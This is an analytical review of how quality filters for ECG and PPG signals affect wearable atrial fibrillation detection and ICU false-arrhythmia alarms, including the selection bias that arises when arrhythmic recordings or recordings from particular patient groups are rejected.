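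The rule that the largest group of windows is clean is also risky, as its designers acknowledge. If a recording is mostly noise, the largest group could be the noise, and the filter would then keep the bad windows and reject the good ones. This is a realistic risk, since half of the AF signal in the Finnish hospital study was bad.

*A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete diagnostic system for ECGs that patients record over several days. A noise detector screens the signal before another network classifies the rhythm. The detector agreed with clinicians' labels on 99.05% of segments. Kontou and colleagues write that the screening reduces misclassifications, but they don't report how the rhythm network performs without it or how much of a typical recording the detector rejects.

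The researchers did make such a comparison for another part of the system, training the rhythm network with and without artificial examples of rare rhythms. Adding the examples raised sensitivity for those rhythms by several percentage points. Testing the noise detector would have been easier because it requires no new training, only running the rhythm network on the same test recordings with the detector switched off.

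### What wearable studies exclude

Researchers evaluating wearable devices often filter out poor-quality recordings before calculating any scores, so filtered and unfiltered results can't be compared. *Comparative Evaluation of Consumer Wearable Devices for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2025) found that consumer devices distinguished AF from normal rhythm very accurately. The researchers excluded tracings of insufficient quality, which they warn may overstate performance. They also showed participants how to use the devices and corrected them when necessary, so the tracings were probably better than those people make alone.

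Quality filtering sometimes removes entire participants. *A Dual‐Modal Wearable PPG Smartwatch with AI‐Enhanced Correction* (2026) excluded 95 participants for poor signal quality, for example because the watch was too loose or the wearer moved vigorously. The accuracy figures therefore leave out people whose watch never fits well, even though they would get no benefit from the device.

Coverage can also vary greatly within a single study. *Clinical performance of an atrial fibrillation burden tracking algorithm* evaluates software that estimates the proportion of time a patient spends in AF. On most of its ECG collections, the quality filter excluded 0% to 6% of the data. On one collection recorded with electrodes in clothing, it excluded 8% to 52%, with the largest losses during vigorous activity such as running. An average over all the collections would hide these larger losses.

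Better recordings can make a filter almost unnecessary. In *External validation of a machine learning-based classification algorithm* (2025), patients with AF recorded their pulse with a smartphone app that told them during the recording if the signal was poor. The software rejected 4.1% of recordings from the first 196 patients. The researchers then revised the feedback, and the software rejected none of the 5,179 recordings from the next 84 patients. Different patients took part before and after the change, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Holding a phone still for a short recording is also much easier than keeping a wristband in place all day. But where the user can try again, feedback avoids the trade-off between accuracy and coverage, because it replaces a bad recording with a good one.

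## Bedside alarms and monitors that combine several signals

In intensive care, an artifact can set off an alarm within seconds. A monitor typically reports asystole, a stopped heart, when it detects no QRS complex for about four seconds. *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms Using Different Methods of Probability and Class Assignment* explains that a detached electrode sets off the same alarm, because its ECG has no QRS complexes either. Movement can add broad, rapid waves that resemble ventricular tachycardia (VT), a run of fast beats that start in the ventricles and can lead to sudden death.

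Manufacturers make bedside alarms very sensitive because missing a cardiac arrest is worse than sounding a false alarm. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* (Johnson, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2016) reports false alarm rates of up to 95%. Staff who hear so many false alarms become desensitised (alarm fatigue) and may miss a real emergency.

Noise is only one cause of false arrhythmia alarms. *False arrhythmia alarms can be reduced by algorithm improvements* compared an old and a new version of one manufacturer's software on stored recordings. Just 24 patients accounted for 81.3% of the false alarms. Twenty of them had pacemakers, and their false alarms came from the monitor's settings. The other four had a conduction disorder called bundle branch block. The new software removed 66% of the false alarms in the remaining patients, or about 12% of the total. A quality filter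 would not have helped the 24 patients either, since their ECGs could be clean.

### What a second signal adds

Many intensive care patients have an arterial line, a thin catheter in an artery that records blood pressure continuously. Almost all also have a PPG from a pulse oximeter. A loose ECG electrode affects neither signal. If the ECG is flat but the arterial pressure still rises and falls 75 times a minute, the heart is beating and an asystole alarm is false. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* used this rule to check asystole alarms by hand. It also accepted a good-quality PPG that pulsed at the patient's usual rate as proof of a false alarm.

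A missing pulse is harder to interpret, because either the heart or the sensor may have stopped working. A quality index that looks for regular pulses gives a low score in both cases. The sample program in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) therefore silences an asystole alarm only if the pulse signal has a high quality score. If the ECG and the pulse signal are both bad, the alarm still sounds, whereas an ordinary quality filter would withhold the decision and could silence the alarm for a real cardiac arrest.

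The two signals can easily fail together. A patient who turns over may both pull on an electrode and pinch the arterial line. The arterial line also has its own artifacts. Flushing it raises the recorded pressure to about 200 mmHg, and a clot in it flattens the pulse waveform.

### Weighting each signal by its quality

Instead of choosing one signal, software can combine them. Li, Mark and Clifford (2009), in *Artificial arterial blood pressure artifact models*, describe a method that they had first developed for heart rate and then extended to blood pressure. For heart rate, it works as follows:

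1. Measure the heart rate separately from the ECG and the arterial pressure, and give each signal a quality score from 0 to 1.
2. For each signal, subtract the previous estimate from the new measurement. The difference is called the residual.
3. Move the estimate part of the way towards the new measurement, using a Kalman filter: new estimate = previous estimate + K × residual, where K = P / (P + R). P is the uncertainty of the previous estimate and R is the assumed noise in the measurement. R is 1 at perfect quality and rises towards infinity as quality falls.
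4. If the quality score is below a threshold, usually 0.5, leave the estimate unchanged.
5. Average the estimates from the two signals, weighting each in proportion to (quality / residual)².

Suppose the previous estimate is 80 beats per minute and false beats raise the ECG measurement to 130. With the settings in the paper, P is about 0.37 after a stretch of clean signal. The value of 20 for R is only an example.

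| ECG quality | R | K | New ECG estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.27 | 93.5 |
| Mediocre | 20 | 0.018 | 80.9 |
| Below the threshold | – | – | 80 |

Step 5 further limits the influence of an unreliable signal. For example, an ECG with a quality of 0.6 and a residual of 50 contributes less than 0.1% of the average when the arterial pressure has a quality of 0.9 and a residual of 2.

This protection fails when both signals are bad, because the weights are relative. Two signals with a quality of 0.2 and equal residuals each get a weight of one half, just as they would with a quality of 0.9. The threshold in step 4 excludes the bad measurements, but the monitor then keeps showing the last good estimate, so it would still read 80 if the patient's heart stopped.

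Holding the last value is reasonable for a few seconds but dangerous for longer. Johnson and colleagues warn that many monitors do this, which can hide important events. They cite a study that recalculated blood pressure from the raw waveform, using strict quality checks, and found periods of low pressure that staff had missed for an average of four hours. A held value should therefore never be grounds for silencing an alarm.

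Li and colleagues tested the method on more than 6,000 hours of recordings from 437 patients and found it accurate even with heavy artifact. But they had chosen high-quality recordings and added artificial artifacts to them, so the test included few of the messy failures that occur on a ward. When setting the threshold, they also accepted an average blood pressure error of up to 20 mmHg, which is large enough to hide a serious drop.

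### The 2015 challenge

The best-known test of software for detecting false alarms is over, but researchers still use its data and scoring formula. Clifford, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015*, collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe, recorded on monitors from three manufacturers. The alarms were for asystole, extremely slow or fast heart rate, VT, and ventricular fibrillation or flutter, in which the ventricles quiver or beat too fast to pump properly. Each recording had two ECG leads and at least one pulse signal, and covered the five minutes before the alarm. Half also covered the 30 seconds after it.

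At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organisers kept only those that a two-thirds majority had called true or false. This excluded the most ambiguous alarms, so the software should do worse on a ward. Teams could train on 750 alarms, and the organisers hid the other 500, of which 157 were true, for the final test.

The scoring formula counted a silenced true alarm five times:

score = 100 × (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced) / (true alarms kept + false alarms silenced + false alarms kept + 5 × true alarms silenced)

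A program that kept every alarm would have scored 31, and one that silenced every alarm would have scored 30. Near the winning score, silencing one more true alarm lowered the score about as much as silencing four more false alarms raised it. That weighting is hard to defend for asystole, where a single missed alarm can be fatal.

| Entry | Signal available | True alarms kept | False alarms silenced | Score |
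|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plešinger and colleagues, real-time winners | Before the alarm | 92% | 88% | 81.39 |
| Fallet and colleagues, retrospective winners | Also 30 seconds after it | 99% | 80% | 85.04 |
| Sample program using pulse quality | Before the alarm | 86% | 38% | 45.07 |

The real-time winners silenced about 300 of the 343 false alarms, but also about 13 of the 157 true ones. With 30 more seconds of signal, the retrospective winners silenced only 1% of true alarms. A hospital could not simply add this delay, because the monitoring standard requires an alarm within 10 seconds of the event.

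The sample program in the last row silenced an alarm if the pulse signal had a quality of at least 0.9 and the heart rate measured from it contradicted the alarm. This simple rule worked poorly. Its designers had warned that it was particularly unsuitable for VT and ventricular fibrillation. VT was also the hardest alarm type for the top teams.

According to Johnson and colleagues, every entry estimated signal quality in some form. The published results do not compare any entry with and without this step, so they cannot show how much it contributed.

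### Alarm models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models do better on VT with much less signal. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) used VTaC, a collection of 5,037 VT alarms from three American hospitals, of which about 29% were true. The paper's network receives only the 10 seconds of signal before the alarm. It kept 95.8% of true alarms, and the published figures imply that it silenced about 86% of false ones. It scored 85.08 on the 2015 formula, compared with 80.08 for the best earlier real-time network on this collection.

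As a second task during training, the network had to estimate six quantities, such as heart rate and the elasticity of the arteries, from its internal summary of the signals. A simple model of blood flow turned these estimates into a pressure wave, and training penalised differences between this wave and the recorded one. An ECG artifact has no counterpart in the blood pressure, so features that respond to artifacts should help little with this task.

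| Training | Score (mean ± standard deviation of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Alarm classification only | 80.84 ± 2.88 |
| With artificial noise and missing sensors | 81.71 ± 2.24 |
| Also reconstructing signals, without the blood-flow model | 84.16 ± 0.68 |
| Also reconstructing signals, with the blood-flow model | 85.08 ± 1.65 |

Reconstruction without the blood-flow model did almost as well as reconstruction with it, and the difference of 0.92 is smaller than the variation between runs. The team nevertheless credits the model with most of the improvement. The error of the reconstructed pressure wave also fell by only 2% to 3% during training. The results are stronger evidence for reconstructing a second signal than for using the blood-flow model to do it.

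In another experiment, the team either removed a pulse signal and marked it as missing, or replaced it with random noise and marked it as present.

| Affected signal | Change in score when missing | Change in score when replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure | −1.33 | −4.98 |
| PPG | −4.85 | −6.42 |
| Both | −5.18 | −10.15 |

A corrupted signal reduced performance more than a missing one, so a filter that detected the corruption and marked the signal as missing could recover part of the loss, or almost three quarters of it for arterial pressure. This is the best case for a filter, because the noise replaced the whole signal and the network had been trained with missing sensors. The figures also come from a single run. A real filter would sometimes discard a usable pulse signal, which could lower performance by up to 4.85 points if that signal were the PPG.

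Results look even better when networks also use signal from after the alarm. Farayola, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings*, also trained networks on VTaC. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues report that the best result from that study kept 94% of true alarms, and that 95% of the remaining alarms were true. They also note that it used six minutes of signal, some of it from after the alarm. The result therefore cannot show how well a monitor would perform at the bedside.

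Newer models are not always better. In *SigmaMedStat*, Ramachandran (2026) trained a network on 498 alarms from the 2015 challenge, using the last 60 seconds of each recording. The network silenced 85% of false alarms but kept only 59% of true ones. Those results would score about 50 under the 2015 formula, far below that year's winners. In 2019, *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* had reported a score of 83.08 using a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with quality indices among its inputs.

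The five-minute recordings used by others contain only data from before the alarm, so a real monitor would have all of it too, though Ramachandran describes the 60-second limit as more realistic. The test may also have been too easy, because the challenge included up to three alarms of each type from one patient and the study split the data by recording rather than by patient.

In the same study, the AUC was 0.706 with one ECG lead, 0.783 with two, and 0.791 with two leads, a PPG and respiration. Most of the gain came from the second ECG lead. The gain from adding the PPG and respiration is too small to interpret, since the same four-signal network reached 0.811 in another part of the study.

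### An audit of published quality indices

Gao, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *Signal Quality Auditing for Time-series Data*, programmed eight published sets of quality measures and tested them on ECGs from the 2011 competition. For each set, they trained a random forest to separate noisy ECGs from the rest, using features from single leads. Selected results are:

| Quality measures | AUC | Accuracy |
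|---|---|---|
| All sets combined | 0.835 | 88.8% |
| Twelve indices from a 2014 study | 0.830 | 88.2% |
| Correlation of each beat with an average beat | 0.826 | 86.3% |
| Three indices from the 2007 heart-rate study | 0.793 | 86.9% |
| Zhao and Zhang's method, as programmed in the NeuroKit2 library | 0.549 | 79.2% |

The top three rows are too close to rank, since the AUC varied by about 0.03 to 0.04 between test rounds. In the last row, a widely used software version of Zhao and Zhang's method hardly beat guessing by AUC, although their own test had given 91.3% accuracy. The two tests used different selections of ECGs, so the software may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, a published accuracy figure is a poor guide to how well a downloaded index will perform.

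Gao and colleagues then tested whether denoising helps to separate real alerts from artifacts. They used 6,537 three-minute ECG windows from intensive care patients whose monitors had raised a heart-rate alert. They computed 22 quality features from each window, once on the raw ECG and once after a neural network had tried to remove the noise, and trained a random forest on each version. The denoised version gave a significantly higher AUC when tested on patients who were not in the training data.

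They suggest this happened because the denoiser cleaned up ECGs that were already fairly good but failed on very noisy ones, which widened the gap between the two groups. If so, denoising made bad recordings easier to recognise but did not make them readable. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a monitor would measure heart rate more accurately from the denoised ECG.

The benefit of denoising may also depend on the type of alert. In the thesis behind the study, *Addressing Time-series Signal Quality in Healthcare Data*, Gao (2022) tested three types of alert and found that denoising improved the AUC for most of them. The later paper reports only the heart-rate alerts.

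### Reconstructing arterial pressure from a PPG

An arterial line can cause bleeding and infection, so most patients have only a cuff that measures blood pressure every few minutes. In *Imputation of the continuous arterial line blood pressure waveform from non-invasive measurements*, Hill, Rakocz and colleagues (2021) trained a network that uses the ECG, the PPG and the latest cuff reading to reconstruct the arterial pressure wave between readings. The network's quality filter shows how much filtering can affect a result.

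The team trained a second network to score the PPG in four-second pieces, using 4,000 pieces labelled by hand. They chose a threshold of 0.811, the lowest at which at least 95% of accepted pieces were valid. The pressure network uses 32-second windows, and a window passed only if every piece in it scored above the threshold.

After this and several other checks, only 7.5% of the recorded minutes remained in one hospital collection and 15% in the other. In the first collection, 45 of 309 patients had no usable data. On the accepted windows, the reconstructed wave had a root-mean-square error of 5.8 mmHg in the first collection and 7.0 mmHg in the second. The main article gives no results for the rejected windows, so the effect of the 0.811 threshold is unknown.

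Some of the other checks used the arterial line, which the intended patients would not have. One rejected any window in which the systolic pressure, the peak of each beat, differed by more than 40 mmHg from the latest cuff reading. This check removes artifacts, but it also removes every sudden collapse in blood pressure of that size, which is when continuous monitoring matters most. Blood pressure seems to have been fairly easy to estimate in the remaining windows. In the first collection, stretching the PPG to fit the last cuff reading gave an error of 6.9 mmHg, only about 1 mmHg more than the network's.

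### A high quality score with a wrong answer

*Validation of a Wearable Photoplethysmography-Based Sensor for Compensatory Reserve Measurement Monitoring* (Gonzalez, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested a soft PPG patch for detecting blood loss. Heart rate and blood pressure can stay normal until someone has lost 15% to 30% of their blood, because the body compensates. An existing neural network uses five seconds of PPG to estimate how much of this ability to compensate remains, from 100% to 0%.

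The team simulated bleeding in 20 volunteers by applying suction to the lower body, which draws blood into the legs. The true reserve at each moment was:

reserve = 1 − (current suction / suction at which the volunteer nearly fainted)

The study measured quality by template matching but did not use the score to discard any windows, so it has no comparison with and without a quality filter. It compares the raw PPG with versions passed through frequency filters. The table shows the filter that gave the highest quality scores, a Chebyshev filter that keeps 0.5 to 8 Hz.

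| Sensor | PPG | Quality index | Heart-rate readings within tolerance | Median error in reserve (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on upper arm | Raw | 0.02 | 2.8% | 36.2 |
| | Filtered | 0.98 | 91.2% | 32.4 |
| Patch on collarbone | Raw | 0.31 | 0.7% | 38.1 |
| | Filtered | 0.82 | 28.7% | 43.8 |
| Finger oximeter | Raw | 0.91 | 82.5% | 18.5 |
| | Filtered | 0.97 | 86.0% | 24.3 |

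On the upper arm, filtering raised the quality index from almost 0 to almost 1 and made the heart rate accurate, but barely improved the estimate of blood loss. The median error after filtering was still 32.4 points, whereas a program that always output 50% would have a median error of 25 points if every level of reserve were equally common. For the finger oximeter, the error was larger after filtering, but the difference was not statistically significant.

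Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the filter distorted fine pulse details that the network relies on. The network had also been trained on data from other sensors, so it may not have recognised the shape of a pulse from the upper arm. In either case, a quality threshold would have let nearly all of this signal through. The team argues that a falling trend may be enough to warn a medic, even if the percentages are wrong.

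The SNR was even more misleading. The collarbone patch averaged 19.5 dB, slightly better than the finger oximeter's 18.4 dB, yet the heart rate it measured was almost always wrong. The SNR formula counted everything up to 5 Hz as signal, including most motion artifact.

### Validation and use in practice

According to Johnson and colleagues, an earlier review of artifact detection in critical care by Nizami and colleagues concluded that developers had built most methods ad hoc, without proper validation, and had rarely tested them in real time. Hospitals seldom used them. Manufacturers had their own quality indices but rarely disclosed how these worked, so outsiders could not check them.

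Removing artifacts by hand is still the best practice for arterial pressure signals, according to Bergmann, Vakitbilir and colleagues (2025) in *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals*. They reviewed 73 studies and could not identify a leading method, because the studies had too few patients, used different recording methods and lacked external validation. Studies of simple threshold methods for slowly sampled pressure had a median of 12.5 subjects. They also found no mention of whether the methods could run in real time.

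Alarm research has made more progress on validation, since VTaC contains thousands of alarms from several hospitals and doesn't split any patient's recordings between the training and test sets. But Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues tested their network only on VTaC. Nobody has yet shown whether the network would let nurses respond faster to real alarms, or how often it would silence a real alarm on a ward.

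## Abnormal heartbeats rejected as noise, and other costs of discarding data

Many quality indices give higher scores to recordings with regular, similar beats, so a filter that uses them can reject a clear recording of an abnormal rhythm. Patients with an arrhythmia may therefore lose more of their data than healthy people, even when their recordings are equally clean.

### Why irregular or oddly shaped beats score badly

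Suppose a filter uses template matching, which correlates each beat in a window with the average beat. One window has eight normal beats that correlate at 0.95 and four extra beats from the ventricles, which are broader and correlate at only 0.4. The mean correlation is 0.77, so a filter with a threshold of 0.8 rejects the window, although every beat in it is easy to read.

Uneven spacing between beats can also lower the score. If the median interval is 850 milliseconds, the software compares the signal from 425 milliseconds before each R peak to 425 milliseconds after it. If the next beat comes after only 400 milliseconds, its R peak falls within that stretch and lowers the correlation.

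Indices based on frequency have a similar weakness. In *Determinants of photoplethysmography signal quality at the wrist*, Charlton, Marozas and colleagues (2025) computed the SNR of a PPG by comparing the power at the main pulse frequency with the power at all other frequencies except its harmonics. If the time between beats in AF varies from 600 to 1,100 milliseconds, the pulse's power spreads from about 0.9 to 1.7 Hz, and the formula counts much of that spread as noise. The paper shows a clear PPG that had a low SNR because the rhythm was irregular.

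Different quality indices fail on different arrhythmias. Daluwatte, Johannesen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing ECG signal quality indices to discriminate ECGs with artefacts*, used alarms from the 2015 challenge to compare 330 clear ECGs showing real asystole or a very slow or very fast heart rate with 133 poor ECGs from false alarms. Template matching separated the two groups well, with an AUC of 0.93. An index of baseline wander reached 0.79 overall but did poorly on asystole, possibly because slight drift dominates a trace without heartbeats. A common upper heart-rate limit of 180 beats per minute would have rejected four ECGs of real tachycardia.

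The good result for template matching applies to rhythms in which the beats resemble one another. The team left out ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation because it was unclear whether these indices suit them, and AF was not among the alarm types. The reviewers had also labelled an ECG as poor when artifacts caused errors in beat detection, and those same errors lower the correlation with a template.

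### A network that rejected a third of AF recordings

Neural networks can have the same bias. Mao and colleagues built their network in 2022 as a student project and posted the paper in September 2026. They tested the network on two collections of ten-second ECGs from Chinese hospitals. They describe the first, Chapman-Shaoxing, as clean, so an ideal filter would have accepted all of it.

| Collection | Rhythm or finding | Recordings | Accepted |
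|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman-Shaoxing | Normal rhythm | 1,826 | 91.0% |
| | Normal rhythm, but fast | 1,568 | 83.2% |
| | AF | 1,780 | 65.8% |
| | Supraventricular tachycardia (fast rhythm from above the ventricles) | 587 | 58.8% |
| Ningbo | Normal rhythm | 6,058 | 90.6% |
| | Early beats from the atria | 975 | 69.8% |
| | ST depression | 275 | 65.5% |
| | Beats triggered by a pacemaker | 265 | 57.7% |

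Irregular timing cannot be the whole explanation, because supraventricular tachycardia and paced rhythms are usually regular. Mao and colleagues conclude that the network fails mainly when the shape of the heartbeat is abnormal. They point out that its training data included no patients with some of these conditions.

That does not explain the result for AF, since 21 of the 24 people in the training collection had it. On hand-labelled ECGs from that collection, the network accepted 1,253 of 1,381 clean recordings, 747 of which showed AF. It must therefore have accepted at least 83% of the clean recordings with AF, even if it accepted all those without. The drop to 65.8% appeared when the network was tested on different patients, with different equipment and electrode positions. The training labels may also have contributed, because the team generated them using rules and template matching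 that it had adjusted to work better on AF.

Some of the rejected hospital ECGs may really have been noisy. But the network rejected 34% of AF recordings and 9% of normal ones, so noise would have to be almost four times as common in AF recordings to explain the difference.

The rejections change the makeup of the data that reach a diagnostic model:

| Chapman-Shaoxing | All recordings | Accepted | Rejected |
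|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,247 | 8,468 | 1,779 |
| With AF | 1,780 | 1,171 | 609 |
| Share with AF | 17.4% | 13.8% | 34.2% |

Suppose an AF detector with 95% sensitivity analyses the accepted recordings. It finds about 1,112 of the 1,171 with AF, which is only 62% of the original 1,780. A test that excluded the rejected recordings would still measure 95% sensitivity. If the detector's specificity is also 95%, its precision falls from 80% to 75% because AF is rarer in the accepted recordings than in the original set. AF is twice as common in the rejected recordings as in the original set.

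### Training on abnormal rhythms

An obvious remedy is to train the quality classifier on clear examples of arrhythmia. Behar, Oster and colleagues (2012), in *A single channel ECG quality metric*, hand-labelled 9,452 ten-second segments from an arrhythmia database and combined them with leads from the 2011 competition. A support vector machine trained on the combined data reached 97.1% accuracy. When they retrained it on the competition data and tested it on the arrhythmia database, it reached 93%. The test sets differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the abnormal examples helped.

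Their larger follow-up, *ECG signal quality during arrhythmia and its application to false alarm reduction* (2013), used more than 33,000 hand-graded segments and 12,000 artificially noisy ones. Accuracy reached 99% for normal rhythm but at best 95% for arrhythmias, and it varied greatly between rhythms. The team recommended training a separate classifier for each rhythm, with its own indices, which would require far more labelled data.

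Choosing an index by rhythm is circular if the filter has to run before anyone knows the rhythm. It makes more sense for a bedside alarm, where the monitor has already generated a tentative diagnosis and the software can check whether the signal is good enough to support it. The accuracy figures are also incomplete because, as Halvaei and colleagues point out in *Identification of Transient Noise to Reduce False Detections*, the 2013 evaluation left out segments with short bursts of noise, on which annotators would probably have disagreed.

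In *Application of Deep Learning for Quality Assessment of Atrial Fibrillation ECG Recordings*, Huerta Herraiz, Martinez-Rodrigo and colleagues later trained a network on five-second segments from a 2017 competition. They put normal rhythm, AF and other arrhythmias in the "good" class and only noisy recordings in the "poor" one. The network accepted 92.4% of AF segments, which the team describes as an improvement of more than 20% over most earlier methods. Like the network of Mao and colleagues, it converts the ECG into an image. The main difference in training is that people had separated AF from noise for this network, while Mao and colleagues used formulas. The 92.4% comes from the collection that supplied the training data, where Mao and colleagues' network also did better. The study did not test whether AF detection improved.

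Some researchers adjust the index instead. *The Utility of a Novel Electrocardiogram Patch Using Dry Electrodes Technology* describes software that removes irregular QRS complexes before comparing successive beats, so that extra beats do not lower the score. But the software may also remove artifacts that resemble irregular beats, making a noisy recording look better than it is.

*Global-key region collaborative noise-aware for electrocardiogram signal quality assessment*, published in August 2026, reports that classifiers using measured features still often perform poorly on atrial fibrillation and fast ventricular rhythms.

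### When noise depends on the patient's state

Even a filter that is equally accurate for every rhythm can introduce selection bias if patients' signals are noisier in some states than in others. This matters especially for AF burden, the percentage of monitored time that a patient spends in AF.

Suppose the filter keeps half of a patient's signal during 16 hours awake and 95% during 8 hours asleep, for a total of 15.6 hours. The patient has AF for 2 of the 24 hours, a true burden of 8.3%. Whether the patient is awake or asleep, the filter is as likely to keep AF as normal rhythm.

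| When AF occurs | AF hours kept | Burden if rejected time is left out | Burden if rejected time counts as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 1.0 | 6.4% | 4.2% |
| Asleep | 1.9 | 12.2% | 7.9% |

Leaving out rejected time can thus bias the estimate in either direction, while counting it as normal always lowers the estimate. Software could correct the error in this example by estimating the burden separately for day and night. AF appears in 1 of the 8 waking hours kept (12.5%), and 12.5% of all 16 waking hours gives the correct 2 hours.

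The correction fails if the filter also rejects AF more often than normal rhythm. In that case:

measured burden = B × a / (B × a + (1 − B) × n)

Here B is the true burden, a is the share of AF that passes and n is the share of normal rhythm that passes. With the acceptance rates from the Chapman-Shaoxing collection, a true burden of 20% would appear as 15.3%. Those rates come from short hospital ECGs, so the error on a wearable could be larger or smaller.

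Gaps also affect the number and length of episodes. If the filter rejects ten minutes in the middle of an hour of AF, software may report two short episodes instead of one long one. Butkuvienė, Petrėnas and colleagues (2021), in *Considerations on Performance Evaluation of Atrial Fibrillation Detectors*, argue against simply discarding noisy segments and advise researchers to test detectors on every record in a database, whatever its quality. Only 7 of the 14 deep-learning detectors they reviewed had been tested this way, compared with 10 of the 13 designed by hand.

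Occasional recordings also introduce error. In *Continuous smartwatch monitoring after atrial fibrillation ablation*, participants recorded their own ECGs, and the researchers calculated the percentage of monitored days with an AF recording. Two participants also had AF during a 24-hour Holter recording, one for 0.12% of the time and the other for all of it. Counting days would give both an AF burden of 100% for that day.

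Near-continuous estimates can do better. *Monitoring Atrial Fibrillation Using Wearable Digital Technologies* cites correlations above 0.97 between smartwatch and implanted-monitor estimates of atrial fibrillation burden. But a high correlation does not rule out selection bias, because estimates that were always 30% too low would still correlate perfectly with the true burden.

Noise can also accompany distress or poor circulation. A breathless patient may be restless, and in shock the body narrows the blood vessels in the skin, which weakens the pulse at the wrist. A PPG filter may then withhold data just as the patient deteriorates. Posture alone has a large effect on signal quality. In the study by Charlton and colleagues, the median SNR was 18.6 dB lying down, 13.7 dB sitting with the hand in the lap and 9.0 dB standing with the arm at the side. A threshold of 10 dB would reject more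 than half of the standing recordings but fewer than a quarter of those lying down. A monitor with this threshold could easily miss a problem that occurs when someone stands up.

### Which groups lose more data

Researchers rarely report rejection rates by age, skin tone or illness. *Automatic ECG Quality Assessment Techniques* (van der Bijl, Elgendi and Menon, 2022) reviewed a decade of ECG quality algorithms and found only one study that had tested its algorithm on people in real time. That study did not describe its participants.

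Skin tone could affect a PPG because melanin absorbs some of the green light that most wearables use. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) measured skin colour with an instrument instead of judging it by eye. Twenty-eight healthy people, ten of whom (36%) had dark skin, cycled while wearing three devices.

| Device | Data missing without a known cause | Share of that missing data from people with dark skin |
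|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 2% | 50% |
| Garmin vivosmart 5 | 2% | 33% |
| SlateSafety BAND V2 | 20% | 85% |

The SlateSafety figures imply that participants with dark skin lost almost half their data, compared with about 5% for the others. The manufacturer sells this armband for monitoring workers, so such a gap could leave some of them unprotected. But a few people could account for most of the loss, and the study did not establish whether a quality filter caused it. The other two devices had too little missing data to show a difference.

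Larger studies have mixed results. Charlton and colleagues analysed wrist recordings from 1,142 people in two groups. At a given level of reflected light, darker skin was associated with a lower SNR in one group, but the association was not statistically significant in the other. When they let the light level vary, the disadvantage disappeared in the first group and reversed in the second. They suggest that a device could maintain signal quality by adjusting the brightness of its light. Very few participants had the darkest skin type, so the study provides little evidence about them. *Reliability and Accuracy of the Fitbit Charge 4 Photoplethysmography Heart Rate Sensor* found no effect of skin tone on heart-rate error, but its participants had only light to medium skin.

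Age can raise or lower a quality score. In the same wrist recordings, the SNR rose by about 1.2 dB per decade of age in one group. Charlton and colleagues think this is because older people have steadier heart rates and smoother pulses, not because the sensor measures them more accurately. Older people with AF lose that advantage because their heartbeats are irregular.

Campo, Elie and colleagues (2022), in *Atrial Fibrillation Detection With an Analog Smartwatch*, report a clearer difference by illness in their test of a Withings watch that records a 30-second ECG. The software labelled 13 of 100 recordings from patients in atrial fibrillation (AF) as "Noise", but only 1 of 113 from patients in normal rhythm. The odds of an inconclusive result ("Noise" or "Other") were 4.3 times as high in patients over 65 and 3.8 times as high in those with a previous diagnosis of AF.

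These factors overlap, since the patients in AF were 12 years older on average. Cardiologists who read the same watch recordings also found more of them unreadable in AF (9 of 100) than in normal rhythm (5 of 113). Some of the AF recordings were probably of worse quality, but the gap was much larger for the software, which suggests that it also treated part of the arrhythmia as noise.

### "Inconclusive" results from consumer ECG devices

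*Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation* (Iqhrammullah, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 studies and found that software gave no conclusive result for 15% of recordings, while people could not read 5%. Excluding one outlier from each estimate changed these figures to 17% and 3%. Most inconclusive recordings therefore seem to be readable by people.

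Part of the gap comes from heart-rate limits. According to the review, the software on three major brands of watch gives no rhythm result below 50 beats per minute. The upper limit is 150 on the Apple Watch, 120 on the Samsung watch and 100 on the Withings watch. AF often makes the heart beat fast, so the upper limits exclude many of the recordings that matter most. The limits are not the only cause, because Apple had the highest inconclusive rate, 20%, despite its wider limits.

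*Evaluation of the performance and reliability of a smartwatch* cites Mannhart and colleagues' analysis of inconclusive results. Poor signal quality explained 13% of them, a slow heart rate 20% and a fast one 8%, while the remaining 59% had no identifiable cause. Better software can classify many such recordings. In *Reducing the burden of inconclusive smart device single-lead ECG tracings*, the manufacturers' programs labelled 133 of 824 recordings inconclusive, and a newer algorithm only 10.

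Published accuracy depends heavily on how researchers count inconclusive results. For the Withings watch, sensitivity for AF was 96.3% with inconclusive results excluded and 77% with every recording included. *Detection of Arrhythmias Using Smartwatches* describes a similar drop, from 88% to 69%, in a study of 734 Apple Watch users by Racine and colleagues. The higher figures apply only to people who get a conclusive result.

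*Patient-Led Smartwatch ECG Follow-Up Strategy After AF Ablation* (Ahluwalia, Abbass and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that gave Apple Watches to patients who were about to have ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to prevent AF. Of the first 1,093 ECGs that patients sent in, the watch left 31% unclassified. Specialists found AF in 52% of those, so an unclassified result was clearly not evidence of a normal rhythm. The 52% is not the rate for all unclassified recordings, because patients were less likely to send ECGs that the watch had called normal, and may have sent the inconclusive ones that worried them most.

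### What to do with a rejected segment

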